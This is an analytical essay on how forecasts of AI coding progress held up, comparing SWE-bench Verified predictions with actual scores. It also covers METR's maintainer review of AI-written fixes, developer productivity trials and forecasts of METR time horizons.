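Manifold's figures of 86% and 82.6% assume that traders spread their probability evenly within each range. The table leaves out forecasts without a clear verdict, such as Manifold's October 2024 market, where the verdict depends on which set of tasks is used. It also leaves out the August 2025 projection of Claude Opus scores, which was too low by an unknown amount. Including it would bring the number of forecasts that were too low to four.

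Nine people on Metaculus forecast when SWE-bench scores would reach 75%. Their forecast counts as close under the official resolution, and also if only single attempts are included. They gave a 7.8% chance to dates before 14 August 2024, which had already passed when the question opened, so at least one of them had probably misread the question.

### By date and by length

The next table groups the same 20 forecasts in two ways. A forecast's length is the time between the date someone made it and the date it was for.

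| Forecasts | Too high | Close | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in 2024 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Made January to April 2025 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Made September to December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Up to 6 months long | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 to 13 months long | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 months or longer | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The forecasts from early 2025 were the worst. They include six of the ten overestimates and two of the three underestimates, both of which were for simple agents.

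No short forecast was too low, and none of the four long ones was too high, though four are too few to establish a rule. A simple explanation is that most of the short and medium forecasts had deadlines before the April 2026 jump, while three of the four long ones had deadlines after it.

The count doesn't depend much on the definition of "close". If only exact matches count as right, 13 forecasts were too high, five were too low and two were right.

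This result depends on very few events. Eight of the 20 forecasts are judged against a single score, Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9%, and three more against the date of the Mythos Preview announcement. The ten overestimates are therefore good evidence that progress in 2025 was slower than most forecasters expected, but much weaker evidence that AI forecasters tend to overestimate progress.

### Passed eventually or passed early?

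Whether a forecast was too low depends on the best score at its target date. By July 2026 the best score was 96.0%, higher than any score in the "Predicted" column, but some forecasts were for earlier dates. A forecast of 88% by December 2025 was too high, because scores didn't pass 88% until about 14 weeks after the deadline.

AI passed the forecast level sooner than predicted in only five of the 20 cases. Two were the forecasts for simple agents, and one was the forecast for 95%. The other two, the forecast for 75% and the forecast of 79.8% for the end of 2025, missed narrowly. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 79.8% five weeks before the deadline.

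Some predictions about other parts of AI in 2025 were much too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions*, a graded list, gives a grade of mostly false to Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. Another person on the list gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous problems in mathematics, during 2025, but none did.

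### Where the opposite impression comes from

The belief that AI always beats forecasts comes in large part from an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor. In 2021 he funded a $5,000 prize pool for each of four benchmarks on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score on each benchmark as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They did badly in the first set of results, in 2022.

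| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| CIFAR-10 (adversarial) | Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

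The MATH and MMLU results were outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. When they made their forecasts, the best MATH score was 6.9%, and they expected it to reach 21% by 2023 and 52% by 2025. Steinhardt had been surprised that the 2025 figure was so high. The score had reached 69.6% by June 2023, passing the 2025 forecast at least two years early. No forecast of the best SWE-bench score fell nearly that far short.

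*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that forecasts were more accurate at the second check. Hypermind's forecasters, despite updating in 2022, were still far too low on MMLU, with a median of 72.5% against GPT-4's 86.4%. Steinhardt and the Metaculus community did much better. The result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast for MATH, a slight overestimate of progress, and at the 66th percentile for MMLU, a slight underestimate. A commenter on *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, the post with Steinhardt's predictions, cited a median MMLU forecast of 83%, apparently from Metaculus, that was about 3 points too low.

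Forecasters in a larger tournament also underestimated benchmark scores. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records on general forecasting questions, about global risks and AI progress. According to its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups underestimated scores on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY, and the superforecasters did worse. At first the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would be above 55% in 2024. Steinhardt shows that it passed that level by mid-2023.

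Even then, the underestimates mostly concerned benchmarks. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where the results of 69 resolved questions fell in the community's forecast distributions. If forecasts are unbiased, results should be spread evenly across the percentiles. Prieto found no sign of bias across all the questions combined, but forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. When forecasters were too optimistic, they often missed by a wide margin, with more results below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. Prieto also cites a 2021 analysis that found weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress, the opposite of the bias now taken for granted.

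Some forecasters had learned from the MATH results before they forecast SWE-bench scores. One participant in the 2022 tournament cited Steinhardt's results as a warning not to underestimate progress. Such lessons may have raised some SWE-bench forecasts, though no one has tested this.

The two benchmarks were also at very different stages. MATH had a score of 6.9% after few serious attempts, so scores could rise a lot and past results were a poor guide. Most of the surviving SWE-bench forecasts were made when the best score was already between 49% and 77%. Nobody seems to have recorded a forecast in late 2023, when the best score was 1.96%. Such a forecast might well have resembled those for MATH.

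### Causes that would make forecasts too low

Forecasts of the best score for 2025 were mostly too high, but the forecast made in December 2025 was too low. Forecasts for simple agents were too low throughout. Any explanation of these errors has to account for their timing.

None of the five forecasts from 2024 was too low. If people had failed to foresee reasoning models, which arrived late that year while people were making these forecasts, the ones made before OpenAI announced o3 should have been too low. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), an early update on the AI Digest survey, says many people were debating at the end of 2024 whether AI progress was about to stall. The survey's median was still 7 points too high. The o3 announcement probably raised people's expectations for 2025 more than reasoning models raised SWE-bench scores that year. But that can't fully explain the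 high forecasts, because Amodei predicted 90% a month before the announcement.

Laboratories also train their models for the kind of work in SWE-bench, and perhaps for the benchmark itself. That should push scores above a forecast that ignores such training. But some survey respondents raised their forecasts to account for it, and scores then fell short. Anthropic has emphasised this benchmark for years, and a cause that is always present can't easily explain why forecasts were too high for one period and too low for the next. Such training would have had to increase suddenly before April 2026, and there is no direct evidence that it did.

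Out-of-date starting scores had mixed effects. AI Digest first gave its respondents a starting score of 55%, which should have lowered their forecasts, so correcting it would have made the median less accurate. AI 2027's starting score of 72% may have been too high. Its forecast of 85% implied a rise of 0.79 in log-odds. The same rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 62.3% gives 78.5%, which would cut the error from 10 points to less than 4. But two weeks after AI 2027 appeared, OpenAI released o3 with a score of 69.1%. The same rise from that score gives 83%, so if the released o3 is the right baseline, the choice of starting score explains only about 2 of the 10 points.

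Better scaffolds explain more, because their effect changed over time. In December 2024 the top score on the official leaderboard rose from 54.2% to 62.2%, 13 points above what Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored in Anthropic's simple loop. The gains then shrank. A few months later, a trader on Manifold complained that the top score had risen only 2.4 points in three months. By November 2025, Anthropic's best parallel-attempt score was only about 1 point above the best single-attempt score, and a minimal scaffold came within about 4 points of it. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, too late to affect any forecast for 2025.

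The statistical model from February 2025 may have missed in both directions because models came to need specialised scaffolds less. As that happened, the scores of simple agents rose and the best systems had less to gain from their scaffolds.

### Did progress slow near the top?

A forecaster who extends a straight line from the steep middle of an S-curve will predict scores that are too high. If the S-curve alone caused the slowdown, the log-odds of the score should have kept rising at a steady rate even as the score itself rose more slowly.

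| Period | Change in best single-attempt score | Rise in log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 49.0% to 71.7% | 0.50 |
| December 2024 to August 2025 | 71.7% to 74.9% | 0.02 |
| August to November 2025 | 74.9% to 80.9% | 0.10 |
| November 2025 to April 2026 | 80.9% to 93.9% | 0.29 |
| April to July 2026 | 93.9% to 96.0% | 0.13 |

Progress was slowest between 72% and 75%, well below any plausible ceiling, and much faster between 81% and 94%, where the S-curve should have made points harder to gain. The S-curve can explain a few points of the error in a forecast like Amodei's 90%, but not why progress slowed so early and then sped up again.

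The early part of the table looks so uneven because of one model, OpenAI's o3. Without its disputed score of 71.7%, the log-odds rose by about 0.12 per month from October 2024 to August 2025, almost the same as the 0.10 of that autumn. On this reading, progress was fairly steady, and the apparent burst and stall arose because OpenAI announced a very high score for a model that nobody could use yet. No other laboratory passed that score until Anthropic did in May 2025. Forecasters in January and February 2025 had just seen it, which is probably the main reason they did worse than the people who answered in 2024.

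### Expecting the recent pace to continue

Forecasters who extend the recent pace will predict too high a score after a fast stretch and too low a score after a slow one. Of the proposed causes, this best fits the timing of the errors. Amodei's forecast of 90% followed ten months of rapid gains, and AI 2027's forecast of 85% was close to a straight line through the Claude Sonnet scores. In December 2025, after a slow year, Manifold's traders predicted that the first score of 95% would come about nine months later than it did.

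Broader forecasts moved the same way. The AI Futures Project reported that its members' expected dates for advanced AI moved later during 2025. After the faster progress of early 2026, a Redwood Research post raised its probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. Ajeya Cotra reported in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that a mid-January forecast of software time horizons already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

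Two forecasts don't fit. In September 2025, after a slow summer, 15 people on Metaculus still expected a score of 90% by early January. The next month, traders in one Manifold market still expected a score of 85.4% at the end of the year. Both groups seem to have kept some of their expectations from the previous winter, although Metaculus' median date had moved later since February.

### A few releases decide the record

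The best score rises only when a laboratory announces a better model, and the steps vary widely in size. From o3 in December 2024 to Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the best single-attempt score rose by 24.3 points in eight steps, counting the two June 2026 records as one. The median step was 1.8 points, but Mythos Preview added 13.0, more than half of the total.

Anthropic took nearly all of those steps. METR reports in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that it studied SWE-bench solutions mostly from Anthropic's models because they had held the record for most of the benchmark's history. A forecast of the best score is therefore partly a forecast of Anthropic's release schedule. If Anthropic had not published Mythos Preview's results, the best published score in April 2026 would have been Claude Opus 4.7's 87.6%, and nobody would have reported 90% until June.

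On SWE-bench Pro, the gain from one release to the next can differ greatly between laboratories. Backlist's *Claude Opus 4.8 scores 58% on DeepSWE Bench, Pass@1*, a page of collected posts, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 50.8%, GPT-5.2 at 55.6% and GPT-5.3-Codex at 56.8%. It lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.3% and Mythos Preview at 77.8%. Someone who followed only OpenAI's models would have had little reason to expect a gain of more than 10 points from any single release.

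Jumps of this size would cause large errors even for a forecaster who knew the long-run pace exactly. But they are no more likely to make a forecast too high than too low, so they can't by themselves explain why six of the eight forecasts for late 2025 were too high. Forecasters probably expected too much after o3 and assumed that a fast stretch of progress would continue. The uneven releases then determined how large the errors were when the forecasts were checked.

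### Moving the deadline by three months

Most forecasts of the best score had a deadline at or near the end of 2025. The table compares some of them with the best single-attempt score on that date and on two other dates. A plus sign means the forecast was too high.

| Forecast | End of August 2025 (74.9%) | End of December 2025 (80.9%) | 7 April 2026 (93.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, five people: 79.8% | +4.9 | −1.1 | −14.1 |
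| Statistical model: 87% | +12.1 | +6.1 | −6.9 |
| AI Digest survey: 88% | +13.1 | +7.1 | −5.9 |
| Amodei: 90% | +15.1 | +9.1 | −3.9 |
| Metaculus, Harvard group: 94.2% | +19.3 | +13.3 | +0.3 |

Forecasts of 87% to 90% look too high when judged in December and too low when judged in April. The best forecasts of 2025 also become the worst, and vice versa. Eight forecasts depend on the 80.9% score. If their deadline had been 7 April, four of the 20 forecasts overall would have been too high, six close and ten too low, instead of ten too high, seven close and three too low. A 6 April deadline would not have changed these counts.

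This comparison is a little unfair, because people would have predicted higher scores for a later date. The survey's median implied a rise from o3's 71.7% to 88% over about a year. Continuing at the same rate in log-odds until 7 April gives 90.6%, still about 3 points too low. Amodei expected a much faster rise, from about 50% to 90% in a year, and the same calculation gives about 96%, or 2 points too high. So even after this correction, whether the survey's forecast was too high or too low depends on the deadline, while Amodei's was too high at either deadline, but only slightly at the later one.

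The wording of a deadline can have the same effect. In late 2025, Manifold traders put the chance that an autonomous agent would resolve 90% of SWE-bench tasks "by 2026" at 8%. If that means before 2026 began, they were right to be doubtful. If it means by the end of 2026, and scores on Verified count, AI reached 90% almost nine months early.

The best-known underestimate in AI forecasting also depended on its deadline. The 50.3% score on MATH came out on 30 June 2022, the day Steinhardt's forecasts resolved. Had they resolved a day earlier, when the best score was about 7%, the forecast of 12.7% would have been almost 6 points too high. But Steinhardt had asked for forecasts for four different years, and the one for 2023 was 49 points too low, which makes it much clearer that the forecasters underestimated progress on MATH. The AI Digest survey asked for SWE-bench Verified forecasts for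 only one date, so nobody can check its respondents' expectations in the same way.

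## Do SWE-bench scores show how well AI does real software work?

SWE-bench scores are a fair guide to which models are better at programming, but a poor guide to how much useful work they do. In March 2026, METR asked maintainers of some of the benchmark's projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed the hidden tests. It concluded that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. Someone could therefore forecast the score perfectly and still be badly wrong about how useful the models are.

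### Small fixes in familiar projects

SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow part of a programmer's job. Brand and Denain report that 87% of its tasks involve fixing bugs, 9% adding features and 4% reorganising existing code. More than 80% of the tasks come from five projects, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

The code changes are also small. Solutions change an average of five lines for tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes, 14 lines for tasks of 15 minutes to an hour, and 50 lines for tasks of one to four hours. The time estimates may be too low because they assume an engineer who already knows the code. METR timed engineers on six of the tasks, and the four estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are too few to correct the estimates for the other 494.

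SWE-bench tasks also come with unusually good descriptions. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared them with 718 requests that developers typed to coding agents. In 88% of the real requests, developers stated only the problem, perhaps with a link or a date. Only 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and Pro contain so little information.

Kim and colleagues then shortened and reworded 381 of the tasks to match the real requests. All seven models they tested scored lower, by 6.4 points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. Missing information caused most of the drop, and casual wording made little difference. For bug fixes, stating what the program should do instead raised the solve rate by about 8 points, while giving steps to reproduce the bug didn't measurably help.

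The 6.4 points may overstate the problem for real users. The hidden tests still checked for behaviour that the shortened request no longer described, so some of the failures were probably reasonable guesses that a user could correct in the next message.

Brand and Denain wrote in June 2025 that very high scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own. They thought engineers would still have to design systems and develop new features. By that standard, the 96.0% score from July 2026 is good evidence of a limited ability, and anyone who forecast 90% was predicting only that ability.

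### Would the projects have accepted the fixes?

METR recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, of which 265 had passed the tests. The changes came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

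The maintainers worked on GitHub, much as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason. They couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks because the code was years old. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models because projects would normally want a fix to include tests.

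Reviewers disagree, and a project's standards change over the years. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged at the time. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its fixes accepted, for example, gets an adjusted score of 50%.

METR found that test scores exceeded maintainer acceptance by an average of 35 percentage points before this correction and 24 after it. Those two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged fixes for about 23%. The correction divides the 23% by 0.68, which raises it to 34%. Maintainers therefore rejected about 60% of the passing fixes, or about 40% after the correction, which METR rounds to half.

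That 24-point gap is more than three times the AI Digest survey's error for 2025 and nearly twice the Harvard group's. Reading the score as the share of issues a model could resolve to a maintainer's satisfaction was a bigger mistake than almost anyone made in forecasting the score.

The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a fix: it didn't properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for instance long-winded or at odds with the project's conventions. The reasons became less serious as models improved. Maintainers accepted hardly more fixes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many fixes that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Claude Opus 4 but wrote noticeably worse code, a difference their SWE-bench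 scores don't reflect.

Some of these rejections could be a matter of taste. METR checked this by asking how close each change was to being acceptable and counting those more than 80% of the way there as successes. About 85% of the human fixes met this threshold, while the models' success rates were still roughly half their test scores.

For forecasting, the trend matters more than the level. If acceptance rises as fast as the test score, a forecast of the score's growth is still a decent forecast of growth in usefulness. METR estimated that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5, but this is weak evidence that the gap is growing. Among models that held the record when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, and on scikit-learn's tasks acceptance rose faster than the test score.

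METR cautions that the result doesn't prove the models were incapable of acceptable work, because they had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. Better instructions about a project's style might have made many of the fixes acceptable. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the study doesn't show how maintainers would treat fixes from the models that scored above 90% in 2026.

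### What the scores did predict

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means both rank the models in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

Much of this agreement may come from the passage of time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which inflates the correlations. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that SWE-bench can distinguish two models released in the same month.

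*A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks*, an informal analysis on LessWrong, gives more specific support for the scores. It groups SWE-bench Verified with tests of practical work, including tests of building websites and using a command line, and OpenAI's GDPval, a set of economically useful tasks. But the same group includes chess puzzles, so the grouping deserves only modest trust.

The best argument for the scores is what programmers did with the models. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They measured commits, the small batches of changes that programmers save as they work.

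Among the earliest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the increase in commits shrank and then levelled off while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models. The increase then grew sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. SWE-bench Verified scores followed the same pattern, rising 2 points from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 and then 6.4 points to Opus 4.5. By early 2026, more than 5% of public commits on GitHub carried Claude Code's signature. That is probably an undercount, since many developers commit its work under their own names.

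This gives some support to using the score as a rough signal of when coding agents would become widely used. But the data cover only about four weeks after the release of Opus 4.5, and a forecaster would have had no reason to expect such a large change in behaviour from a 6-point gain.

### Did developers get faster?

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known evidence against using SWE-bench scores to judge how well AI does real software work. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in their own projects from February to June of that year, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

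Other people's forecasts were even further off. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), economists expected a speedup of 39% and machine-learning experts one of 38%. This comes close to a direct test of whether knowing a model's SWE-bench score helps people predict its effect on real work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 62.3% on SWE-bench Verified had been public since February 2025, so the experts didn't have to forecast it, but they still got the direction of the effect wrong.

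The kind of work seems to matter a lot. In an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types, developers hired online finished a standard, self-contained exercise 56% faster, though they estimated a gain of only about 35%. SWE-bench tasks come from large, mature projects, like the work in METR's trial, but each has a clear description and a definite finish, like the Copilot exercise.

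The slowdown probably didn't last. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so AI could have had no effect on either group's speed.

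METR thinks these estimates are too low because the trial missed the developers and tasks that gained most from AI. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time. This fits METR's explanation, but the data can't show how large the gains were on tasks that nobody submitted.

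Surveys give much larger numbers. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded. Both can be true if people use AI for extra jobs that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive chart when a plain table would have been enough.

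Several findings suggest that even the lower figures are too high. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures of value. METR was able to review public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. In the first trial, participants had overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

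Time savings can also be estimated from records of people's work. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time people spent. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. They cover only tasks on which people chose to use Claude Code, so they are weak evidence of the savings over a whole week's work.

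### From more code to more software

Faster programming doesn't necessarily lead to more finished software. Two large studies tracked the gains from coding agents through the stages of production. The GitHub figures below are for agents that work alongside a developer, 21 to 30 weeks after the developer first used one. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) instead compared 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times or not at all.

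| Stage | GitHub developers (Demirer and colleagues) | Companies (Chen and Stratton) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +741% | +30% |
| Commits | +109% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +65% | +23% |
| Finished work | +20% (releases) | No significant increase (completed tasks) |

The company figures are lower partly because they average over everyone at a firm, including people who rarely use the tools. Chen and Stratton ruled out an increase of more than 12% in completed tasks. They also found no sign that the tasks had become larger, which could have hidden a real gain.

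Both studies suggest that people are the bottleneck. After companies adopted agents, code reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. METR's maintainer study would lead one to expect this, because if many fixes that pass their tests still aren't good enough to merge, someone has to read them and send them back. SWE-bench doesn't measure that work. If a model's score rose from 80% to 96% but its code took as long to review as before, a company using it might not finish many more projects.

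The gains are even smaller by the time they reach users. Demirer and colleagues found that developers were publishing more new apps on most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen on any of the four. People may need time to discover the new apps, or many of the apps may not be very good.

The two studies end in late 2025 and March 2026, before any model had scored above 90% on Verified. More recent evidence is mostly about AI companies themselves. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes an assessment that METR carried out from August to October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Much of the evidence again came from tasks with clear answers, so it shares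 some of the weakness of SWE-bench scores.

Usefulness is also much harder to forecast than a score because people don't agree on how to measure it. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and counted 187 different indicators of productivity or related outcomes. A typical study used five. A forecaster who predicted in 2024 that AI would make programmers "50% more productive" by 2026 could be right if productivity is measured by commits but wrong if it is measured by releases.

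AI 2027 predicted too much progress on SWE-bench but slightly too little revenue for OpenAI. It also overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research, which the AI Futures Project attributes mainly to having overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. An accurate forecast of the SWE-bench score wouldn't have corrected that mistake.

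## How have forecasts of coding ability done on other measures?

Forecasts of other coding measures have also been too high in some cases and too low in others. The most closely watched measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. The AI Futures Project considers the trend in time horizons the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. Some forecasters expected horizons to grow faster in 2025 than they did, while a prominent forecast for 2026 looked too low within weeks.

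### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's first study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks that take people from a second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick which of four file names is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

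METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks without human timings, it used researchers' estimates. It then ran each model about eight times on each task, counted each run as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve for each model:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h and β are fitted parameters. The chance is 50% when t equals h, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The parameter β determines how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance.

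tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.81. With that value, the curve gives GPT-5 an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

These chances are averages over very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time and failed about a third every time. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. The people METR timed were new to each task. When METR timed fixes to its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained that code, so a two-hour horizon means roughly two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer.

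### A measure that can outgrow its tasks

Time horizons have no maximum, but by early 2026 METR had few tasks long enough to measure the newest models. Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR's suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress.

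Choices in the analysis also affect the results more as fewer tasks remain that models can't do. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but changed older models' much less. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

The growth rate is much easier to measure than any one model's horizon, because an error in the human task times tends to shift all the models' horizons together. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by allowing for errors in those times. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The doubling time could still be wrong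 if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested.

Doublings of the time horizon may not all represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rose steadily with length above 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

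The length of a very long task is also hard to define. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because different people could do them separately. Cotra points out that many software projects that take months can be divided in much the same way. A team can split up a month's work on an online shop, for example, though debugging one failing test is hard to divide. In the same post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra passes on a colleague's suggestion to measure how long a large team would need instead. If that is the better measure of difficulty, horizons based on one person's time should now start growing faster than exponentially.

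### Why did horizons double so fast on SWE-bench?

For 2024 models, METR found a doubling time of 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and 143 days on its own tasks. For SWE-bench, METR used reviewers' estimates of how long each fix would take.

METR's explanation is that the reviewers underestimated how long the easiest tasks take. Suppose an early model can handle fixes that reviewers estimate at 5 minutes but that actually take 20, and a model released a year later can handle fixes that take an hour by either measure. Task length then grows twelvefold by the reviewers' estimates, doubling every 3.3 months, but only threefold by the actual times, doubling every 7.6 months. Progress looks faster with the reviewers' estimates because they make the early model look less capable than it was.

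Using the wrong rate would have made a long forecast badly wrong. The table starts from the 110-minute horizon that METR's paper gives for o3, released in April 2025, and projects it forward to 20 November 2026.

| Doubling time | Source of the rate | Projected 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | METR's tasks, models from 2019 to 2025 | 13 hours |
| 143 days | METR's tasks, models from 2024 | 31 hours |
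| 70 days | SWE-bench Verified, models from 2024 | 590 hours |

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have horizons of about one working week, or 40 hours, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. METR had added longer tasks by then, so the comparison with o3 isn't exact, but the forecast based on the SWE-bench rate was about 15 times too high.

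METR's forecast relied mainly on the slowest of these rates, the 2019–2025 trend. METR extended it to a horizon of 167 hours, or one month of work, and got a central estimate of mid-2029. A model with a 40-hour horizon needs two more doublings to reach 167 hours, which would take until about mid-2027 at the current pace. METR had noted that the faster 2024–2025 trend would give a date of 2027 or even late 2026, but it had little confidence in a trend based on seven models.

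Even the rate for a single past year is uncertain. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggests that time horizons may have doubled every four months in 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), ryan_greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for the same year. A forecaster could have made very different predictions for 2026 depending on which estimate they used.

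### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and at that rate they would reach somewhat under 20 hours. Cotra chose a higher figure because growth might recently have sped up.

Less than two months later, Cotra called the forecast "much too conservative". Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February, so one more doubling in the next ten months would have been enough to reach 24. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but found the results on individual long tasks persuasive. Agents had also written a C compiler and ported a large game, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure it.

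The January forecast looks too low, since 40 hours is already at its 80th percentile. The March guess looks too high so far. Getting from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at the reported pace, and less than six weeks of the year remained when METR published its update. A newer model could still jump that far. But as with forecasts of SWE-bench scores, the forecast made after a slow year was cautious, and the one made soon after a sudden gain was very high.

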